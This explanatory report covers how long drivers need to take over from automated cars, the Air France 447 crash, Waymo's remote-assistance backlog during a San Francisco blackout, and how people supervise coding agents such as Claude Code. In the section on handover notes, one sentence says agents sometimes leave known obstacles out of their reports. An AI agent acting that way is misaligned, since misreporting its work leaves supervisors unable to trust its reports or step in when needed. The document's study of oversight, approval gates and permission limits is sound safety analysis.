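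The highlights published with the paper by Merat and colleagues give a shorter figure, about 15 seconds, based on measurements of the vehicle and the driver's eyes. The two figures probably refer to different stages of recovery. Both are several times the average takeover time.

Drivers can avoid an obstacle before their steering has settled, as most did in the experiment by Gold and colleagues, but the car wanders more than usual within its lane. This hardly matters on an empty, straight motorway, but it could in a narrow lane through roadworks. If the roadworks are the reason for the handover, the driver will reach them while their steering is least steady.

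### The slowest drivers

Takeover times have a long tail, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but some people take a very long time. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time is normally distributed, has this shape. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their 520 mean takeover times from studies better than a normal distribution did. They did not have individual drivers' times, so what follows is only an illustration.

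Suppose that the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5. The time that a given share of drivers exceeds is then

$$t = 2.5 \times e^{0.5z}$$

where *z* is 2.33 for the slowest one in 100 and 3.09 for the slowest one in 1,000. One driver in 100 needs more than 8.0 seconds, and one in 1,000 needs more than 11.7. The mean is only 2.8 seconds, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found. If a fleet of cars makes 100,000 takeover requests a day, about 100 drivers a day will take longer than 11.7 seconds.

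These times do not yet include a buffer. The next table shows the share of drivers who would have too little time with three time budgets.

| Buffer needed | 7-second budget | 10-second budget | 15-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 4 seconds | 36% | 4% | 0.15% |
| 6 seconds | 97% | 17% | 0.5% |

The result is sensitive to the spread. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.7 instead of 0.5, one driver in 100 would need more than 12.7 seconds instead of 8.0. This is hard to settle by experiment, because many studies have only about 20 participants, and a group that size has an 18% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their averages to decide what time budget is safe.

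Sleepy drivers probably account for some of the slowest takeovers. Having closed eyes before the request added 1.19 seconds on average, but a participant with closed eyes isn't necessarily asleep. Tiredness can also affect how well drivers take over. Liang describes a 2019 experiment by Feldhütter, Ruhl and colleagues in which drivers had five seconds to take over. The tired drivers braked harder, chose less suitable paths and had a higher risk of crashing than the alert ones. A car that only checks how soon the driver touches the controls could miss these problems.

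### How much time researchers recommend

Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that tested fixed time budgets, with recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. For the ten studies that reported both a recommended budget and a typical takeover time, they subtracted the takeover time from the budget to find how much time remains after the driver's first action. This buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than two-thirds of the recommended time, while takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds.

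The six-second average is a rough estimate. One study recommended 15 seconds, and without it the average would be 5.3. Three of the recommendations were minimums, two of seven seconds and one of eight. In eight of the 11 studies, the recommended time budget was the longest or only one tested. Researchers who compare only four and seven seconds and recommend seven haven't tested whether nine would be better.

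In a simulator experiment, Liang tried to find the best buffer, the time left after a driver takes control, directly. All 57 drivers had seven seconds to take over, in three densities of traffic and with memory tasks at three levels of difficulty. Nobody crashed, and drivers felt safest and braked most gently when the buffer was five or six seconds.

Every driver had seven seconds to take over, so only those who did so within one second had at least six seconds left. The experiment therefore compared quick takeovers with slow ones. Quick drivers may have done better because they were more skilled or because the situation was easier, so giving slow drivers more time might not have the same effect.

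After each takeover, Liang also asked the drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. For a median takeover time *T*, the budget they preferred was approximately

$$0.86\,T + 6.14$$

seconds. A driver who took three seconds would have liked 8.7, and one who took six would have liked 11.3. This is more direct evidence on what drivers want, although they were judging budgets that they had not tried.

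### Is ten seconds enough?

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car normally has to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it may begin to stop by itself. This is reasonable for average drivers, since it is longer than the 8.65-second total of Liang and colleagues' figures. Walch and colleagues also judged ten seconds adequate in an earlier survey of 17 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite. By Liang's formula, ten seconds is enough for the typical driver who takes up to 4.5 seconds to respond.

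In the illustrative distribution, about one driver in eight takes longer than that. More time also doesn't remove the effect of difficult traffic. Liang cites an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2021) in which heavier traffic led to more abrupt braking and acceleration and a less stable path, whether drivers had seven seconds to take over or ten.

The ten-second rule works well as a waiting time before the fallback begins. Under the regulation, the car keeps driving after the ten seconds are up and then brakes to a stop, so a driver who needs 12 seconds is still in a car that is under control. If the car switched off instead, a few slow drivers would be in great danger.

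A driver who has taken over may not be ready to drive. Someone who grabs the wheel after nine seconds, looks at the road and ends the handover may still not understand why the car requested it. The fallback no longer protects this driver, and their steering may take another 15 to 40 seconds to settle.

Some events leave less than ten seconds anyway. The car that detected roadworks at 150 metres had only 4.2 seconds, less than the shorter time budget in the experiment by Gold and colleagues, where drivers stopped needlessly and swerved onto the hard shoulder. But a longer budget is easy to provide for a planned exit, because the map already contains the exit. At 130 km/h, five more seconds means starting the handover 181 metres earlier.

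### Budgets that adapt to the driver

A single time budget is too short for some drivers and longer than others need. With an adaptive time budget, the car predicts how long this driver will need to take over in this situation, adds a buffer, and times the takeover request accordingly.

Liang proposes adding a buffer of 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver watching the road who is predicted to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds in total, and one holding a phone who is predicted to need five would get 10.3.

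Around three seconds, the rule oddly gives slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets 8.4. A smooth formula, such as the one for preferred budgets, would avoid this.

Liang found that the adaptive budgets were closer to what drivers wanted than a fixed seven seconds was, with an average error 13% smaller. The improvement is modest and the baseline was weak, since most drivers had found seven seconds too short. A fixed nine seconds might have done about as well. The drivers also never experienced the adaptive budgets, so nobody knows yet whether they would have taken over more safely with them.

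In *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, Tanshi and Söffker (2024) also adapt the budget to the situation. Their formula sums the driver's response time and the time the manoeuvre takes, and allows for driving experience. They compared a fixed seven-second budget with budgets of four to six seconds in three simulated situations: a stationary car on a motorway at 130 km/h, a motorway exit at 50 km/h, and a right turn on a country road at 80 km/h. The seven-second budget suited only two of the three situations.

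Predicting the takeover time is the harder part for the car. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can show whether the driver's hands and feet are ready. Cameras can follow the driver's gaze, but poor light or an obstruction can interfere. Heart-rate sensors and similar devices pick up a lot of noise. In Liang's experiment, a model given only the driver's characteristics, such as age and driving experience, was off by about one second on average. Adding measures of awareness and spare capacity reduced the error to 0.88 seconds, but some of these, such as how soon the driver first looked at the mirrors, can be measured only after the takeover request.

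An error of one second is large when the typical takeover time is under three. As with engines, the direction of the error matters. Overestimating the takeover time makes the request slightly early, but underestimating it takes away part of the driver's buffer. A cautious design would therefore allow for a slow response. In the illustrative distribution, one driver in 20 takes more than 5.7 seconds. Allowing 5.7 seconds for the takeover and 5.3 seconds for the buffer gives a total of 11 seconds.

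### What adaptive budgets require of the forecast

An adaptive budget still can't exceed the car's lead time. At 130 km/h, a car travels 372 metres in 10.3 seconds, more than twice the detection range the regulation requires. Liang limits the proposal to situations the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway or severe weather, and leaves sudden obstacles to the car's own fallback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers work on longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles instead of trying to make drivers respond faster.

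The forecast must also be fairly precise about when the limit will come. Suppose a weather service indicates that the car will reach fog in 12 to 20 seconds, and the driver needs 10.3 seconds to take over. The car has to allow for the earliest case, so it makes the request after 1.7 seconds. If the car reaches the fog after 20 seconds, the driver gets 18.3 seconds of warning and may spend most of that time looking at a clear road. An imprecise forecast leads to early requests even if the car predicts the driver's response perfectly.

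Slowing down gives the driver more time and lets the car's own sensors detect the fog longer before the car reaches it. The car can then replace the weather service's rough estimate with a measured distance while the driver is still preparing.

### Do drivers ignore early requests?

One objection to long time budgets is that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. In an earlier experiment by Tanshi and Söffker, drivers had eight seconds to handle fairly simple situations at 70 to 80 km/h, and they put off responding. Liang also cites a 2025 experiment by a different group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in which drivers were most satisfied with an interval of seven seconds and paid more attention to their other task when the interval was nine seconds.

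Liang and colleagues combine such findings in an upside-down U curve. Takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak, and then slowly get worse. The curve is their qualitative proposal, and nobody has yet measured where it peaks. They suggest that the decline after the peak mostly affects efficiency and the driver's experience, while safety remains high.

Other results in their review don't fit a peak at seven or eight seconds. One study compared time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15. Another tested budgets up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. In a third study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

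A late response is also not always a bad one. The drivers with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds on average, which left them about 40 seconds to settle in. The danger is that drivers decide the request is a mistake and don't respond at all. They are more likely to do so if they can't see a reason for it, and if the car's earlier requests were often unnecessary. A countdown to a named exit gives them a reason, unlike an unexplained alarm on a clear road.

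### Warning in stages

One proposal is to send the driver two requests, first to prepare and then to take control. Liang says the time between them gives the driver some comfort, because no immediate action is necessary. The second request must still leave enough time for the takeover and any manoeuvre needed afterwards.

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and a weather service reports fog one kilometre ahead, the car will reach the fog in 36 seconds. It immediately warns the driver of the fog and displays a prompt to put the phone away. Ten seconds before reaching the fog, when it is 280 metres away, the car issues a takeover request. By then the driver has free hands and has had 26 seconds to look at the traffic. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that free hands and an expected request each shorten the takeover time, although the two effects cannot simply be added.

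Splitting the takeover request into two messages makes false alarms less disruptive. If the fog has lifted, the car can withdraw the first message, and the driver has lost only a few moments of reading. The car can therefore send the first message on an uncertain forecast, while the fog is still far away, and send the second once it has better information. But drivers who often receive a first message without a second may learn to ignore it, and would then be no better prepared than with a single request.

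The first message also tests whether the driver is available. If the driver is asleep and doesn't react, a car that warns in stages can detect this up to 26 seconds earlier than a car that makes a single request, which detects it during the last ten seconds. The earlier detection leaves more than 700 metres of clear road in which to slow down and look for a safe place to stop.

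## Pilots, remote operators and supervisors of software agents

Drivers usually take over a car within a few seconds. An airline pilot can take the controls just as quickly but still not know what has gone wrong four minutes later. People who help driverless cars remotely or supervise software agents also have to understand a situation they weren't watching, and they may have to deal with several cars or agents at once.

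### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, concluded in its final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

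| Time (UTC) | Seconds since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, and one co-pilot says he has the controls |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
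| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot moved the stick almost at once, so this takeover took only seconds by the measure that researchers use for drivers. But he repeatedly raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and at cruising height the margin below that angle is small. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the A330 had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. The crew needed to lower the nose and descend, but neither co-pilot identified the stall.

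The aircraft's warnings made the problem harder to understand. Its computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

The stall warning was misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again.

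The crew probably had no more than about 97 seconds to save the aircraft, since the BEA considers that it was probably already too late when the captain returned. He had not seen what had happened and would have needed to ask, but there was no time for questions. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything".

Other crews might have made some of the same mistakes. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that none of the crews had used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant.

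### What a forecast could have added

The aircraft's speed readings could not have given a useful early warning, because they first became inconsistent at about 2:10:04, one second before the autopilot disconnected.

Four minutes before the disconnection, one co-pilot told the cabin crew to expect more turbulence. Two minutes later, the co-pilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid clouds on the weather radar. Neither mentioned that ice crystals might block the probes, although Air France had informed its pilots about earlier incidents.

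A more specific forecast would have warned the crew that they might lose their speed readings and the autopilot, and included the instruction to hold a steady pitch and thrust if that happened. The co-pilots could have reviewed the procedure beforehand, and the disconnection would have surprised them less. The captain could also have stayed in the cockpit until they had crossed the storm zone, delaying his rest by about 15 minutes.

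Such a forecast would probably produce many false alarms. Thousands of flights cross this zone every year without incident, and meteorologists know little about the mix of ice and water in clouds above 30,000 feet. Suppose ice blocks the probes on one crossing in 10,000, and a forecast flags the riskiest 5% of crossings, including nearly all the dangerous ones. It would flag about 500 crossings for each one that lost its airspeed readings. Airlines might accept so many false alarms if a warning only kept the captain in the cockpit for another 15 minutes, but probably not if it required a long detour.

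A forecast also can't replace training. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Expecting the autopilot to disconnect would have helped them only if they had also known how gently to handle the aircraft.

Some of the help the co-pilots needed did not depend on prediction. The flight computers had a monitoring function to detect blocked probes, and it worked. If the screen had shown unreliable airspeed as the cause, the co-pilots would have had a much better chance of finding the right procedure. Because of earlier incidents, Airbus and Air France had also begun to replace the type of probe involved. Air France modified the first of its aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.

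### Remote help during the San Francisco power cut

Unlike an airliner, a driverless car can usually stop while it waits for help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars. They might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a path round an obstacle, but the car drives itself and can reject their input. The driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that its trucks must also stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the road.

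On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person to confirm that they can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area.

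A stopped robotaxi may be safe for its passengers and still endanger other people. During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

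Waymo's remote assistants normally respond quickly. According to the company's letter to Markey, about 70 are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, and a car receives advice within "a matter of seconds" on average. The car usually resolves the problem itself before anyone answers. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 0.25 seconds if the centre is abroad, so a faster connection would have made little difference to a car that waited two minutes.

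### Why simultaneous requests lengthen the wait

Suppose ten remote assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 60 requests arrive evenly over six minutes, an assistant is always free and every car gets an answer in 30 seconds. If all 60 arrive at the same moment, the assistants can take only ten at a time. The first ten cars still get answers in 30 seconds, but the last ten wait three minutes. The average wait rises to 105 seconds, although the number of requests is the same.

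The wait keeps growing if requests continue to arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. With an arrival rate *λ* and a lower answering rate *μ*, a car that asks after *t* minutes waits

$$W = \frac{\lambda - \mu}{\mu}\,t$$

minutes before an assistant is free. At 30 requests a minute, ten assistants fall behind by ten requests every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. If the rate then drops to ten a minute, the assistants need another half-hour to clear the backlog.

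Staffing based on average demand doesn't protect against this, because a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once. Waymo's remedy is to send the cars information about the power cut so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests. If that halved the requests in the example to 15 a minute, ten assistants could keep up.

Calling in more assistants would also work, but only with enough warning. If ten more need ten minutes to start work, 100 cars are waiting by then, and clearing that backlog takes another ten minutes. A warning ten minutes before the surge would prevent that backlog. Waymo may have had that much time in San Francisco. According to the Voice of San Francisco, the company's product director, Chinmay Jain, said the cars coped well early in the blackout and the requests built up towards the evening. A useful forecast would only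 have had to show how many cars were heading for dark junctions, not which of them would need help.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. If they take requests in turn, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind dozens that are blocking nobody. SFCTA says that Waymo has since introduced a form of triage. But a request's urgency can also depend on the other cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some driverless taxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free them in a particular order.

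Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The queue example supports this view, since every car in it behaves as designed. But the design also contributed, because each car that needs confirmation lengthens the queue.

### Wrong answers and remote driving

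A quick answer from a remote operator can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes how a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. All seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity the companies have.

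Remote driving is more demanding than giving advice, because a person steers and brakes the car over a wireless link. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainees employed to drive cars remotely through Las Vegas, with a safety driver in each car. Over 14,292 km, safety drivers took control because of a trainee's error 183 times, or once every 78 km.

| Reason for the intervention | Share |
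|---|---|
| Too slow to respond to other road users or obstacles | 37.7% |
| Leaving the lane | 22.4% |
| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 19.1% |
| Misjudging a light that was turning red | 7.7% |

Interventions became much less frequent over the first 400 km of experience, then levelled off. Trainees with less than 200 km accounted for 27 of the 35 interventions for late braking. In 25 of those 27 cases, the trainee had seen the sign or signal and named it aloud but didn't brake adequately. Hans and Adamy suggest that this was partly because a remote driver feels less of the car's motion.

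A remote driver who notices a hazard is therefore not necessarily ready to handle it. The study doesn't measure takeover time, since the trainees were already driving when they made their errors. Someone taking over a moving car without warning would face the same difficulties and would also have to work out what was happening. The study covered only daylight, dry weather and roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph, and some of the interventions may have been precautionary.

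### Supervising software agents

A coding agent can usually pause without blocking a road, and its files will be the same when the supervisor returns. The supervisor can therefore take as much time as necessary to take over, and the main drawback is delay.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In the median turn, the agent worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. A user who is probably still thinking about the task after 45 seconds may be busy with something else after 45 minutes.

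Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. They also let the agent work without individual approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

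Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic gives these common reasons for its stops:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
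| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

These figures show that the agent responds to difficulty, but not that it stops at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary. Claude classified the sessions, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations to check the classifications.

Some of these stops are easier to foresee than a failure. Before it starts, an agent can test its access to every system it needs, while the supervisor is still at the desk. If it instead discovers a locked database 40 minutes later, the supervisor has to return to the task and recall what it was about. The agent can often point out vague instructions at the start too. Neither check requires the agent to estimate its chance of success, which agents do poorly.

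Neither Anthropic's study nor the experiments on agents' forecasts measure how long a person needs to understand an agent's work after being away, which would be the equivalent of drivers' takeover times. The 45 minutes that an agent worked can't substitute for this figure, because a supervisor might understand a long but simple task in one minute and need half an hour to follow a few subtle changes to a program.

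Review time matters most when one person supervises several agents. Suppose each agent works for an hour and then stops, and the supervisor needs ten minutes to understand its work and answer. Each agent's cycle takes 70 minutes, so one supervisor can keep seven agents busy. With 14 agents, a full round of reviews takes 140 minutes. Each agent spends 70 of those minutes waiting, and the 14 agents get no more done than seven would. If better explanations cut the review to five minutes, the same supervisor could keep 13 agents busy.

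### Actions that an agent can't pause or undo

From a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of what agents did through its public programming interface was irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The interface doesn't show whether an action was real or part of a test. Other actions may be reversible in principle but cause harm before anyone can undo them. Anthropic's examples of agents' work include trading cryptocurrency, installing updates on live websites and moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory.

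Pausing can also be dangerous, depending on where in a task the system stops. A laboratory robot that stops halfway through moving a container of sodium may leave it somewhere unsafe, and a software agent that stops halfway through updating a live database may leave customers with a mixture of old and new records.

The warning has to come before such actions, and early enough for a person to understand the situation. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to check a mailing list, an agent that asks for approval one minute before a scheduled mailing has asked too late, unless it can postpone the mailing.

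An agent can often identify an irreversible action before taking it, just as a car with a map can locate its motorway exit before reaching it. A supervisor can therefore require approval for particular kinds of action, however confident the agent is. At Anthropic's average rate, a task with 500 actions would include four irreversible ones, and a person can check four more carefully than 500. But these actions are concentrated in certain tasks, so an agent that writes to customers may need approval constantly, while one that edits a draft may never need it.

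This rule fails if the agent doesn't recognise that an action is irreversible. A deleted file, for example, may be recoverable only if there is a backup. Restricting the agent's permissions gives some protection, because software can then block the deletion without relying on the agent's judgement.

### What a handover note should contain

The same evidence suggests what an agent should tell a supervisor when it stops, although none of these sources tested written handover notes. In the table's invented example, an agent loses access to a payment system while importing invoices.

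| Contents | Why a supervisor needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of the stop | The screens on Air France 447 listed consequences without the cause | The access key expired at 14:00 |
| What happened, in order, including failed attempts | The captain returned without knowing the sequence of events | Imported 3,200 of 5,000 invoices, then tried the key twice more |
| Which information is unreliable | The co-pilots did not know which readings to trust | The total on the summary page is incomplete |
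| The next deadline and what happens if nobody acts | Waymo's assistants had many cars waiting, some more urgent than others | Payment reminders go out at 18:00, some to customers who have paid |
| The decision required | Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice | Supply a new key or cancel the reminders |

The note should begin with the cause and the deadline. On Air France 447, the screen displayed many messages in quick succession, and reading them distracted the co-pilots from flying the aircraft. A supervisor who receives a complete log of 500 actions may similarly struggle to find the one that matters. The log is still useful for checking the note, especially because agents sometimes leave known obstacles out of their reports.

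Operators can respond badly even when they have good information. Before the captain of Air France 447 went to rest, one co-pilot briefed the other on the turbulence, the clouds and the radio contacts. The captain left no instructions for crossing the storm zone, but the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found no flaw in how information was passed on that would have changed the outcome if corrected.

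Researchers could test a handover note by timing how long supervisors take to identify what is wrong and choose a suitable next step. This would be a better measure than the time to their first command, because a supervisor can type "continue" within a second without understanding the problem.
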